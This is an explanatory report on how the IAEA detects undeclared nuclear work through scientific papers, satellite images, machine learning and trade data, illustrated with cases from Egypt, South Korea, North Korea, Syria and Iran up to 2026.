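The laser experiments therefore came to light because of the new duty to declare, and probably also because of the prospect of sampling. The institute knew that inspectors had already tried to see the centre and would soon return to take samples with cotton cloths. Papers on laser separation may have drawn the IAEA to the centre, but the only reason the IAEA gives in its report is that it wanted to confirm what the centre was doing.

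Open sources did expose the chemical experiment, more than twenty years after it took place. The experiment used 700 grams of uranium oxide and raised the share of uranium-235 only just above the natural 0.71%. Its aim was to find out whether the process could reach 3%, the level for power-reactor fuel.

The plutonium case shows that even good physical evidence can take years to produce an admission. In November 1997, IAEA samples from hot cells in Seoul contained two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. Sampling at hot cells was new, so the IAEA treated the result with caution. It raised the matter two years later, but South Korea did not admit to separating plutonium until March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the finding in 2003. Scientists had dissolved a small fuel assembly in April and May 1982, yet South Korea's inventory report dated 31 May 1982 listed it as still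 in the reactor core.

The Director General found that the quantities were not significant and saw no sign that the experiments had continued, but he called the failure to report them "a matter of serious concern". The Board shared this view, according to the chair's conclusion, which the IAEA (2004) published on 26 November. The Board closed its discussion without referring South Korea to the Security Council.

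The cases of the two countries suggest that literature searches work best for research that scientists saw no reason to hide. South Korea said that only the institute's president had authorised the laser experiments and that about fourteen scientists took part. A group like that could easily publish its results on other elements and leave out the uranium.

### Satellite images

The IAEA uses satellite images to check a state's declared buildings, much as it uses papers to check declared research. An analyst can compare a recent commercial image with the site map the state submitted under the Additional Protocol. If the image shows a building that isn't on the map, the IAEA can ask the government what it is.

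Analysts also compare two images of the same place from different dates, pixel by pixel or object by object. This technique, called change detection, can reveal new construction, fresh mining or activity at a plant that the state says it has closed. Parada and colleagues note that vapour from cooling towers, or discharges into nearby water, can help analysts estimate how much nuclear material a facility uses or produces. The IAEA can compare this estimate with the operating records the state has supplied.

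Images also help inspectors decide beforehand which buildings to see and find out where the entrances are. An image can show which building has changed since the last declaration, which helps the IAEA justify its request for access. It cannot show what people are doing inside. Photographs of Tuwaitha in the 1980s would have shown the buildings that Iraq had not declared, but probably not the enrichment research in them.

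The number of images the IAEA acquired each year rose from 556 in 2017 to 1,768 in 2023, according to Parada and colleagues. The 2025 figure of more than 2,800 is about five times the 2017 total, but it averages only about 15 images for each state with a comprehensive agreement. The IAEA presumably buys most of the images for places it already has some reason to watch.

### Machine learning

The IAEA uses machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, for more than the relevance ranking in OSIS. It has also tried a program that sorts documents by the parts of the physical model they concern. Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude (2024), who work at the IAEA, also describe change detection in satellite images and automatic comparison of particles from environmental samples with a worldwide database in *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges in the Collection*.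 They write that these methods have improved the collection and review of information.

Figures to support such claims are hard to find. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which summarises a workshop with 30 outside experts, claims improvements in finding and prioritising open-source items and in reviewing surveillance footage. Neither it nor the Oak Ridge report gives error rates.

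The most important measure of the software is how often it ranks an important item near the bottom of the list. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 items arrive in a day and ten of them matter. If the software passes on nine of the ten, along with 5% of the rest, the analyst reads about 59 items instead of 1,000 but will probably never learn about the tenth. Software trained on past cases may also be worst at recognising a new kind of case. The IAEA could estimate how many important items the software misses by asking analysts to read a random sample of those it ranked low.

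Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, could also summarise documents and answer analysts' questions. They sometimes produce made-up answers that sound plausible, which the workshop's participants regarded as unavoidable with the technology of the time. Parada and colleagues discuss a partial remedy called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first searches a chosen library for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model can then base its answer on those passages, and the analyst can check it against the original documents.

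This works less well if the library does not contain the answer, as the workshop summary also warns. This is common in safeguards. When an analyst asks whether a state has an undeclared enrichment laboratory, usually no document mentions one, and a model may still answer confidently. The summary concludes that AI can neither replace the IAEA's analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions.

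### False and repeated reports

Language remains a problem, as does volume. In 2009 the IAEA had too few people to translate everything it wanted. It was testing machine translation and using regional collection centres set up with help from member states. Machine translation has improved greatly since then, but someone still has to obtain documents such as a provincial institute's technical bulletin before software can translate them.

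Repeated reports can make evidence seem stronger than it is. Suppose a news agency reports that a state is building a secret enrichment plant, and nine newspapers carry the story. If the report is only as strong as a weak indicator in the earlier calculation, it triples the odds of such a plant and raises the chance from 1% to about 3%. An analyst who mistook the ten articles for independent reports would triple the odds ten times and get a chance of more than 99%. Analysts can avoid this error by tracing each article to its origin and counting that origin once, but this can be difficult if the newspapers have rewritten the story or omitted its source.

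Some false material in open sources is deliberate. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, written for an IAEA symposium in 2022, lists the scientific literature among the sources that false information could compromise. Parada and colleagues warn that a state could use AI to forge satellite images, either to incriminate another country or to hide its own work. Doctored images are older than AI, and Parada and colleagues cite a Swedish agency that covered a government headquarters with trees and fields on aerial photographs. Generative AI mainly makes forgery easier. A forger can now produce a paper, several news reports and a picture that all support one another, so agreement between such sources is much weaker evidence.

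The IAEA's main defence against false information is to compare different kinds of evidence. Subject specialists assess open-source items before the IAEA combines them with declarations and inspectors' results. Barletta and colleagues write that the IAEA also seeks independent corroboration of information from other governments. Some checks need only "google searches and common sense", a phrase Parada and colleagues borrow from the memoirs of Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General during the Egyptian and South Korean cases. An analyst can look up whether a paper's authors have published before and whether their laboratory has the equipment they describe. If a satellite image looks suspicious, the analyst can order another from a different company. Environmental samples are harder to fake, because the forger would have to get particles of the right composition into the right building.

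These checks help against false material, but they do not help the IAEA find work that nobody has written about. A government that knows the IAEA reads its scientists' papers can forbid them to publish, though it may still have to buy their equipment abroad.

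## How does trade data point to undeclared nuclear work?

Few countries make everything a nuclear programme needs. Through a procurement outreach programme started in 2006, the IAEA asks governments and companies to report suspicious orders for nuclear-related goods. The premise, which Tarvainen explained in *Unfair Trade* (2009) while heading the IAEA's trade analysis unit, is that anyone developing a hidden nuclear programme has to buy sensitive items on the open market, and that these purchases leave traces.

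A single attempt to buy equipment can leave several records. Suppose the buyers for a secret centrifuge plant want twenty high-grade pressure sensors. The first company they approach finds the order odd, refuses it and tells its government. The second sells them the sensors, and a customs office records the shipment. Some countries release such records to data companies, and most add the shipment to their trade statistics. If the buyers also want goods designed specifically for nuclear use, such as centrifuge rotors, the exporting state may have to report that sale to the IAEA.

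| Kind of data | Who provides it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Declared exports | Exporting states with an Additional Protocol | Item, quantity, date and intended place of use, for goods in Annex II |
| Customs statistics | Statistics offices and the UN | Total value and quantity of one class of goods traded between two countries in a month or year |
| Single-shipment records | Mostly private companies, for a fee | Description, value, quantity and date, and often the names of buyer and seller |
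| Refused or suspicious orders | States and firms, voluntarily | What a buyer asked for, even if nobody sold it |

### Libya and the Khan network

In December 2003 Libya announced it would give up a secret nuclear weapons programme. Much of the programme's equipment came from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work. That October, Western governments had stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates had an Additional Protocol in force, so neither had to report such an export to the IAEA.

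Tarvainen writes that some governments had been following signs of undeclared work for some time. The IAEA had also noticed "weak indications" in Libya but could not tell whether they were important. Tarvainen does not describe these indications, so it is hard to judge whether better analysis would have uncovered the programme.

The IAEA was poorly prepared for Khan's network because it had learned to look at each state as a whole, while the network crossed borders and included private businessmen. The IAEA had no tools designed for that. An odd order in one country and an unexplained factory contract in another could easily end up in different files. Several weak indicators can together justify a question that none of them would justify alone, but only if one analyst sees them all.

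In November 2004 the IAEA set up the Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit to combine what it knew about procurement networks. The unit investigates known networks and looks for unknown ones. The IAEA began an outreach programme in 2006 and had contacted about 20 states by the end of 2007. *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade* (Baute and Ardhammar, 2018) reports that the IAEA's analysts sent about 90 trade reports in 2017 to the groups that evaluate states. Baute and Ardhammar, both IAEA officials, believe that trade analysis has strengthened safeguards. This is plausible, but the number of reports does not show how likely the analysts would be to find another network like Khan's. They also warn that procurement networks keep adapting to export controls.

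### What exporters declare

A state with an Additional Protocol has 60 days after the end of each quarter to report its exports of Annex II goods. If it exported none, it submits a "null declaration" (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021), which lets the IAEA distinguish a state with nothing to report from one that forgot.

Export reports are valuable because they come from the seller's government. The IAEA can learn what a state has bought even if that state has no Additional Protocol or wants to hide the purchase. It learns much less from buyers, who only confirm reported sales on request and have no duty to mention a sale the exporter left out.

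*States' reporting of Annex II exports (AP) and the significance for safeguards*, a set of slides by Sevini, Chatelus and colleagues, uses an invented case to show how analysts can use the reports. State A is expanding its declared centrifuge plant. In one year it makes about 10,000 rotor tubes, assembles about 3,000 centrifuges and exports 1,000 tubes to State B. If each centrifuge uses one tube, about 6,000 tubes are left. State A may be storing them for the next stage of its expansion, or may have scrapped some. Fewer tubes may also be left over than this suggests, because some centrifuge designs join several tubes into one rotor. But 6,000 centrifuges would fill a substantial secret plant, so an analyst would want to know where the tubes are.

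The analyst also has to check the tubes against State B's declarations. If State B has declared a centrifuge plant, the tubes should match what the plant needs and what State B says it has assembled. If it has declared neither a plant nor any assembly work, the tubes are a strong indicator of undeclared nuclear work, and the IAEA has good reason to ask for an explanation. The IAEA similarly compares the nuclear material one state reports shipping with what another reports receiving.

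### HS codes

A centrifuge plant also needs many dual-use goods that Annex II leaves out, such as machine tools. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states (45 in 2009) coordinate their export controls, keeps a separate list of these goods. IAEA analysts look for the listed goods in customs data.

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System (HS), which the World Customs Organization designed. It divides all traded goods into about 5,000 groups, each with a six-digit code. Chapter 90 includes optical, measuring and medical instruments. Heading 9026 contains instruments for measuring liquids and gases, and subheading 9026.20 contains those that measure pressure. Countries can add more digits, and the EU uses ten, but only the first six are the same everywhere.

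Export control lists describe items by technical details that rarely matter for customs duties, such as an item's accuracy and the metal it is made from. One controlled item can therefore fall under several HS customs codes, and one code can cover several controlled items along with a great many ordinary ones. Zirconium, a metal used to encase reactor fuel, has three relevant codes. Code 9026.20 covers both sensors suitable for a centrifuge plant and ordinary pressure gauges.

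*Understanding nuclear trade*, by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, describes The Big Table, a tool that the Joint Research Centre built to help the IAEA's trade analysts with this problem. It links the control lists to technical handbooks and HS codes. Experts made some of the links by comparing pairs of documents, and the software combines these to derive others. For example, the Nuclear Suppliers Group lists one type of pressure sensor as item 3.A.7. The EU lists the same sensor as 2B230, and an EU table connects 2B230 to HS code 9026.20. The Big Table joins these links, so an analyst who starts from 3.A.7 gets the HS code without knowing the EU's list. Analysts can also attach notes to a link, such as the typical price of the controlled item.

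### Finding pressure transducers by price

Versino and colleagues use the pressure transducer to show how price can help. Centrifuge plants use these sensors to measure the pressure of uranium hexafluoride, the gas they enrich. Controlled transducers cost around 1,000 dollars in about 2010, more than an ordinary pressure gauge but less than the most sophisticated instruments.

The researchers took two years of monthly exports from around the world to one unnamed country under code 9026.20. For each exporting country and month, they divided the total value by the number of instruments to get the average price, or unit value. They kept only the entries with a unit value between 800 and 1,200 dollars, which matches the price of controlled transducers. An analyst could start by finding out what these shipments contained.

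A few invented months show when the filter works.

| What one country shipped in a month | Total | Unit value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 controlled transducers at $1,000 | 20 for $20,000 | $1,000 | Finds them |
| 20 controlled transducers at $1,000 and 980 gauges at $50 | 1,000 for $69,000 | $69 | Misses them |
| 20 gauges at $100 and 20 advanced instruments at $1,900 | 40 for $40,000 | $1,000 | False alarm |

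The filter is therefore most useful where trade is small, because a month's total may consist of a single order. Where trade is heavy, cheap gauges can pull the average price far below that of the transducers. Single-shipment records avoid much of this problem because the analyst can calculate the price of each shipment.

A hit means that some instruments crossed a border at about the right average price. They may not have met the control specification, and even if they did, chemical plants and chip factories use the same transducers, so a hit is a weak indicator. It matters more if the country has no industry that would need such instruments, or if imports of other centrifuge equipment rise at the same time. The absence of a hit is also weak evidence, because a smuggler can write a false price on the customs form or declare the goods under another code.

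### How much of the trade is nuclear?

The IAEA cannot investigate every code that might contain something useful to a nuclear programme. Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020*, rank the codes with a simple formula:

P(nuclear | HS) = P(nuclear | NSG) × P(NSG | HS)

P(NSG | HS) is the share of trade under an HS code that meets a specification of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). P(nuclear | NSG) is the share of those controlled goods that buyers use for nuclear purposes. As a hypothetical example, if 2% of the goods traded under a code were controlled and buyers used 5% of those for nuclear purposes, 0.1% of the trade would be nuclear. For the Atlas, specialists in trade controls and nuclear technology estimated only the order of magnitude of each share.

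Seventeen groups of goods ranked highly enough to be in the Atlas. Uranium ore, natural and enriched uranium, unused reactor fuel and reactor parts received the highest rating. Beryllium and heavy water were rated high, while tungsten articles and nickel powder were rated low. Pressure transducers are not in the Atlas.

The IAEA seems to set its priorities in a similar way. Mead reports in *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* that analysts regularly monitor uranium and reactor parts, but look into pressure transducers, lasers and carbon fibre case by case. This is a sensible use of their time, but the goods they watch most closely are the ones a secret programme would have most reason to keep out of customs records. A high rating isn't grounds for suspicion by itself, because most trade in reactor fuel goes to known power stations.

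The latest edition of the *Nuclear Trade Atlas* (Versino, Heine and colleagues, 2026) appeared in May 2026 as a book and an online tool. Its data run from 2020 to 2024 (Joint Research Centre, *Nuclear Trade Atlas Data 2020-2024*), and anyone can use them to see which countries trade these goods with each other. They are much less useful for early warning because they don't include purchases made after 2024.

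The data come from UN statistics in which the exporter and the importer usually each report the same trade. The Atlas uses a version that reconciles the two reports where they differ. This gives a better picture of world trade, but it can remove differences that would be useful clues. If Germany reports selling zirconium to a country that reports buying none, an analyst would want to know why, so analysts should check the original reports.

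### Who bought it?

Trade statistics can show that a country bought pressure instruments, but records of individual shipments are often needed to tell who in the country bought them. *Trick of the Trade* (Margolin, 2020) used shipment records to study the suppliers of the nuclear programmes in Pakistan and India, two nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. Margolin did the study for C4ADS, an American non-profit research group with no part in IAEA safeguards.

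For Pakistan, the researchers started with more than 100 organisations that the US or Japanese government had listed for trade restrictions. They searched more than 4 million shipment records covering four years for these organisations' names, allowing for different spellings. They then used patterns of trade and links between companies to identify 46 more organisations as highly likely to be buying illicitly for the nuclear programme. A third of the 33 main suppliers to the known buyers were in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates or Singapore, where goods often change ships on their way elsewhere.

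For India, the researchers began with published tenders, in which public bodies invite companies to bid for contracts. They found 222 companies that had contracted with nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. Seven of them had contracts to supply the Rare Materials Plant, which enriches uranium in centrifuges. Stewart (2014), in *Open Source and Trade Data for Non-proliferation*, treats such tenders as a separate category because a nuclear programme itself publishes them to find suppliers. A secret programme would presumably be more careful about what it published.

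Margolin's results show that shipment records can add a great deal to what is already known about a programme. Finding an unknown programme would be harder, because there would be no list of buyers or facilities to start from. There is also no independent check on how many of the 46 organisations really bought for the nuclear programme, so the method's error rate is unknown. Many countries don't release shipment records, and those that do may leave out part of their trade. Margolin also notes that corrupt or politically motivated officials sometimes falsify records or fail to make them.

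### Orders that nobody filled

If a company refuses an order, the goods never reach customs, so the IAEA can learn about the attempt only if someone tells it. Marinova (2014), in *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities*, writes that several member states give the IAEA the full original details of enquiries their specialist suppliers have received. An enquiry may give a false or vague purpose, but the buyer still has to describe the goods. A request for a sensor that can withstand uranium hexafluoride is much stronger evidence than a 1,000-dollar import under customs code 9026.20. It can also arrive earlier, while the programme is still trying to equip its plant.

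Companies have reasons to cooperate. Tarvainen mentions penalties of up to 100 million dollars for breaking export controls and the risk of losing the right to export. Governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they refuse an export licence, so that the buyer cannot simply try another country. In 2009, however, the IAEA did not regularly receive notice of these refusals.

Volunteered information is also likely to be one-sided, because it comes from companies careful enough to report strange enquiries, and others may just fill the order. If a procurement network learns which suppliers report enquiries to their governments, it will buy from others, and the number of reports may fall just as the network becomes more successful.

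### Estimating how fast a state could move

Trade data can also affect safeguards when nobody has done anything suspicious. The time a state would need for each step of an acquisition path depends on what its industry can make or import. *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* (Ardhammar et al., 2021) says that information about trade and industry directly changes the estimated time, and therefore the type, intensity and frequency of safeguards.

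Analysts gather it from several places. Business directories list manufacturers, which the analysts then look up one by one to find out what they really make. The IAEA also has records of the equipment and training that it has itself provided to states as technical assistance. For customs statistics, Versino, Marinova and colleagues (2018), in *The use of trade statistics to map States’ nuclear related industrial capabilities*, explored a measure called revealed comparative advantage:

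revealed comparative advantage = the product's share of a country's exports ÷ its share of world trade

If beryllium makes up 0.03% of a country's exports and 0.01% of world trade, the index is 3. The country is probably good at producing beryllium, although a port that re-exports other countries' goods could get the same score. Analysts can also calculate the index for imports, where a high value may mean that the country uses a lot of the product or depends on foreign suppliers.

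The invented state in the earlier table would need five years to build a centrifuge plant. If analysts then found that it had begun to export carbon-fibre tubes and had imported many precision machine tools, they could cut their estimate to three years.

| Path | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium from the declared reactor | 4½ years | 4½ years |
| Highly enriched uranium from mined uranium | 6 years | 4 years |
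| Highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel | 5 years and 2 months | 3 years and 2 months |

The plutonium path has gone from the fastest of the three to the slowest. The IAEA would have reason to move some of its effort from the reactor to the search for a centrifuge plant, and perhaps to count the unused reactor fuel more often. The estimate depends only on what the state's factories could do, so the state may simply have a growing aircraft industry.

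If the estimate was wrong and the tubes were too crude for centrifuges, the IAEA would have reduced its monitoring of the reactor for no good reason. Inspectors and engineers can correct such errors by trade analysts, who may know a product only by its HS code.

### What trade data miss

Free-trade zones are a particular problem for customs data. Tarvainen notes that trade controls there may be minimal, and that a government may not know everything that happens in its own zones. The exporting country's statistics may also record only the first destination. If a company sends goods to Dubai and a middleman forwards them to Libya, the exporting country may list them as a sale to the United Arab Emirates.

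Some countries publish no trade data. Their partners' statistics can partly fill the gap, unless the partners don't publish any either. Even countries that publish detailed figures may withhold one that would reveal a single company's business. The EU and several other countries do this, Versino and colleagues explain in *Understanding nuclear trade*. The rule makes sense for protecting commercial secrets, but it can hide a rare shipment from a specialist manufacturer that a safeguards analyst would want to see.

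The most basic limit of trade data is that it misses goods a state makes at home. In *Innovation in Safeguards R&D and EU Contributions to Strengthening the Global Safeguards*, Janssens, Cojazzi and colleagues consider a state that already makes centrifuges for a declared plant and secretly makes some more. They call detecting this extra production a major challenge. Analysts can still look for imports of special materials or extra manufacturing machines, which the state may need. But a machine tool is a weaker indicator than a centrifuge rotor, and a state that imported enough machines ten years ago may not need to buy any now.

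Transfers of knowledge are even harder to track. Sevini, Caponetti and colleagues point out that the Additional Protocol does not require states to declare transfers of technology to other countries. An engineer can e-mail the drawings for a centrifuge without leaving a customs record.

The Protocol's lists are also old. Annex II reproduces the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of specially designed nuclear goods as it stood in October 1995. The group has revised the list many times since, making about 50 changes in a single review between 2010 and 2013. According to Sevini, Chatelus and colleagues, the group now controls nuclear-grade graphite, which some reactors use to produce plutonium, from 1 kg upwards. The threshold in Annex II is 30 tonnes in twelve months, so a state could import 29 tonnes in a year without any of it appearing in the exporters' reports to the IAEA. States can report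 additional items voluntarily, although the reporting form is designed for items with an Annex II number.

Janssens and colleagues propose updating the annexes and having states report imports more systematically. They also want a database of export control violations and wider use of trade data to look for dual-use goods. They don't think it realistic to ask every state to declare all its dual-use imports, which seems right given how many ordinary factories use these goods. To companies that fear industrial espionage, they reply that negotiators overcame the same objection when they drew up the NPT, and that the Protocol already obliges the IAEA to protect confidential information. This is reassuring about how the data would be handled, but it doesn't give governments a reason to take on the extra work.

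Governments had already considered some of these changes. In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors set up an advisory committee, Committee 25, to look for ways to strengthen safeguards. The Secretariat proposed that the Board ask all member states for information on exports, suspicious enquiries and refused licences. Providing it would have been voluntary, but Tarvainen reports that the committee could not agree on any specific recommendation. In September 2006 the committee also discussed updating the annexes, but members raised a wide range of objections and did not reach agreement. The IAEA was left to approach governments one at a time through its outreach programme, and each government could decide what to pass on.

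## What has the method found, and what can it do without inspectors?

In most of the largest known cases of undeclared nuclear work, the IAEA got its first lead from someone else. The table covers the seven best-known states. Iran has two rows because a separate lead in 2018 produced new findings.

| State | What first pointed to undeclared work | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Special inspections after the Gulf War, helped by reconnaissance photographs | Captured equipment and documents; Iraq's admissions |
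| North Korea, 1992 | Samples that IAEA inspectors took at a declared plant | Further analysis showed undeclared reprocessing, but the IAEA never established how much |
| Iran, 2002 | A press conference by exiled opponents of the government | Inspectors' visits and samples in 2003; Iran's admissions |
| Iran, 2018 | Information from another state | Samples from three locations in 2019 and 2020 |
| Libya, 2003 | Western intelligence and an intercepted ship | Libya's disclosure, then inspections |
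| Egypt, 2004 | Papers by staff of its Atomic Energy Authority | Inspections and Egypt's admissions |
| South Korea, 2004 | Samples, open sources and its own new declaration | Inspections and South Korea's admissions |
| Syria, 2007 | Israeli and American intelligence | The IAEA's assessment of 2011; disclosures by a new government in 2026 |

The IAEA has been much better at checking leads than at finding them. Among the five states with larger programmes (Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria), its ordinary safeguards work produced the first lead only in North Korea. Reading scientific papers helped it expose much smaller work in Egypt and South Korea. As far as the public record shows, trade data did not provide the first lead in any of the seven states.

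### North Korea, 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only in April 1992. North Korea then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant and sampled the plutonium and some of the waste.

These samples contained a kind of clock. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock starts again from zero each time someone separates plutonium. After t years, the ratio of the two isotopes is approximately:

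americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Plutonium from a single campaign in 1990 should therefore have given a ratio of around 10% in 1992. Instead, the IAEA found several ages, which pointed to campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium that North Korea presented also did not match the waste it was supposed to have come from.

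The ratio shows when someone separated plutonium but not how much. The IAEA needed to examine the rest of the waste to determine the amount. The United States supplied satellite images of two apparent waste sites near the plant, one of which North Korea had tried to hide under earth and trees. In February 1993 the Director General showed the images to the Board and asked for the special inspection that North Korea refused. The next month, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's roughly 8,000 fuel rods in a way that destroyed the evidence of how it had run the reactor.

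The IAEA found that North Korea's declaration was false within months of its first inspection there, but it could not measure the missing plutonium or compel access to the waste. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

North Korea last expelled IAEA inspectors in April 2009, and the agency has since relied mainly on satellite images there. Steam or warm water leaving a reactor can show that it is running, but enrichment is harder to see. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon and told them it held 2,000 centrifuges. Satellites could photograph the building's new roof, but no public analysis seems to have identified the enrichment plant under it before the visit.

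### Syria, 2007–2026

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building near the Euphrates in Syria's Deir al-Zor province, where Syria had declared nothing to the IAEA. For more than seven months, no government gave the IAEA its evidence of what the building had been. In April 2008 the United States released photographs, some from inside, of what looked like a reactor built with North Korean help. False walls and a false roof had disguised its shape. The Director General criticized Israel for bombing first and the United States for waiting so long, because inspectors could have established the facts while the building was standing.

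By then Syria had cleared the rubble and put up another building in its place. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, which the IAEA thought unlikely. Syria then refused further access to the site, and any access to three locations that the IAEA suspected were connected with it.

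For the next three years the IAEA had to work mostly from a distance. It compared the size and layout of the destroyed building with those of known reactors, studied the pumps and pipes that could have brought cooling water from the river, and looked at Syria's purchases. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared (IAEA, 2025). The Board reported Syria to the Security Council the following month, but the Council took no action. Israel publicly admitted the attack only in 2018.

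In 2025 the IAEA reported many particles of processed natural uranium in samples from one of the three suspected locations. The Jerusalem Post reported that the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's had no information that could explain them. But on 17 July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the same government wrote to the IAEA about another site and invited it to inspect. In ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi recalled that inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach the material there.

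The site held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, or seven significant quantities. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports that 55 tonnes of this was in fuel rods and the rest in scrap and waste. Excavation at the bombed site had uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The IAEA also established that Syria once had a plant for making the fuel, and inspectors visited a store with large quantities of graphite, as Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports.

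The IAEA's 2011 conclusion was therefore right. This is good evidence that analysts can identify a facility from images, a few samples and other states' information, even after its owner has tried to destroy the evidence. But they already knew where to look, because of information from other governments and Israel's bombing of the site. The IAEA found the uranium only after Syria told it where to go. Syria must have made most of the fuel by about 2007, almost two decades earlier, since Murphy (2026) reports that the reactor was nearly complete when Israel destroyed it. Uranium metal in a sealed room needs no cooling water and very little electricity, so satellite images may have shown no sign of it.

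### Iran, 2002–2025

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. This was open-source information, but of a different kind from what an analyst finds by searching journals. Many observers suspect that a foreign intelligence service had supplied it. In December an American research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, published commercial satellite images of both sites and identified Natanz as a probable enrichment plant. The IAEA's Director General visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw centrifuges there. The plant at Arak was for heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium.

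Iran had a legal defence for not having declared Natanz, because its arrangements with the IAEA at the time required it to supply a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. That defence did not cover uranium it had imported in 1991 without reporting it, or centrifuge tests with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. Iran renovated the workshop before it let inspectors take samples in August 2003, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. That autumn Iran admitted the tests. It blamed most of the highly enriched particles on second-hand centrifuge parts, and the IAEA later found that samples from Pakistan broadly supported this explanation.

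In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, under a mountain at Fordow. A few days later the American, British and French leaders said that their intelligence services had been watching it for years. Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol at the time.

The next large lead also came from intelligence. In April 2018 Israel announced that its agents had taken an archive on past nuclear weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. It shared the documents with the IAEA and publicly named a second warehouse, at Turquzabad on the edge of the city. Containers that had stood on the site were gone by the time inspectors took samples there in February 2019, but the samples contained particles of processed natural uranium.

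The IAEA asked for access to two more locations, Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for several months and then let inspectors visit in August and September 2020. Samples from both places also contained uranium particles. A fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, was of little use for sampling because Iran had demolished it many years earlier.

Iran dismissed the documents as forgeries and suggested that saboteurs might have contaminated some of the sites. Forgery cannot explain the uranium particles at Turquzabad, and although sabotage could, saboteurs would have had to contaminate three separate locations. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian had been part of an undeclared, structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Turquzabad had stored nuclear material, contaminated equipment or both until 2018.

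On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate fully over these locations. On the same day Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began a bombing campaign that day, which the United States later joined.

### What satellite images showed after June 2025

The IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of June. Its Director General and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Director General's report of 4 June, describes what the IAEA could learn from commercial satellite images in the meantime.

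| Place | What the images showed | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel complex at Isfahan | Regular vehicle traffic around an entrance, which the IAEA raised with Iran on 6 February | Why the vehicles were there, and whether the enriched uranium was still inside |
| Enrichment plant at Natanz | Damage to the entrance buildings, seen on 3 March | The condition of the plant and its nuclear material |
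| Heavy water plant at Khondab, near Arak | Severe damage, seen on 29 March | Whether Iran had suspended all its heavy-water work |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Nothing the IAEA could link to the plant | Its exact location, its condition and whether it held nuclear material |

Images were a good way to check for bomb damage. The IAEA saw the damage at Natanz nine days before Iran first reported an attack there, and at Khondab it confirmed within two days what Iran had reported. At Isfahan it saw vehicles that could have been bringing in building materials or taking away uranium, so it asked to visit. Iran replied the same day, saying that the tunnels there had been "subjected to illegal military attacks", but it did not explain the traffic.

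The uranium is the most serious gap. The IAEA's last estimate is for 13 June 2025, when Iran had a total of 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. About 440.9 kg of it was enriched to as much as 60%, compared with roughly 90% for weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that, and the IAEA calculated the rest from the plants' past operation. If all 440.9 kg was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Since that date, the IAEA has been unable to report the size, composition or location of the stock. Grossi spoke in June 2026 of a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

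Even if the inspectors return, they may not be able to settle the matter. They have lost what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits that shows nobody has moved or changed the material. They would have to measure it again, some of it perhaps under rubble. If they accounted for 90% of the most highly enriched uranium, the missing 10% would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. It might be lost in a collapsed tunnel or hidden elsewhere, and the inspectors could not tell which from accountancy alone.

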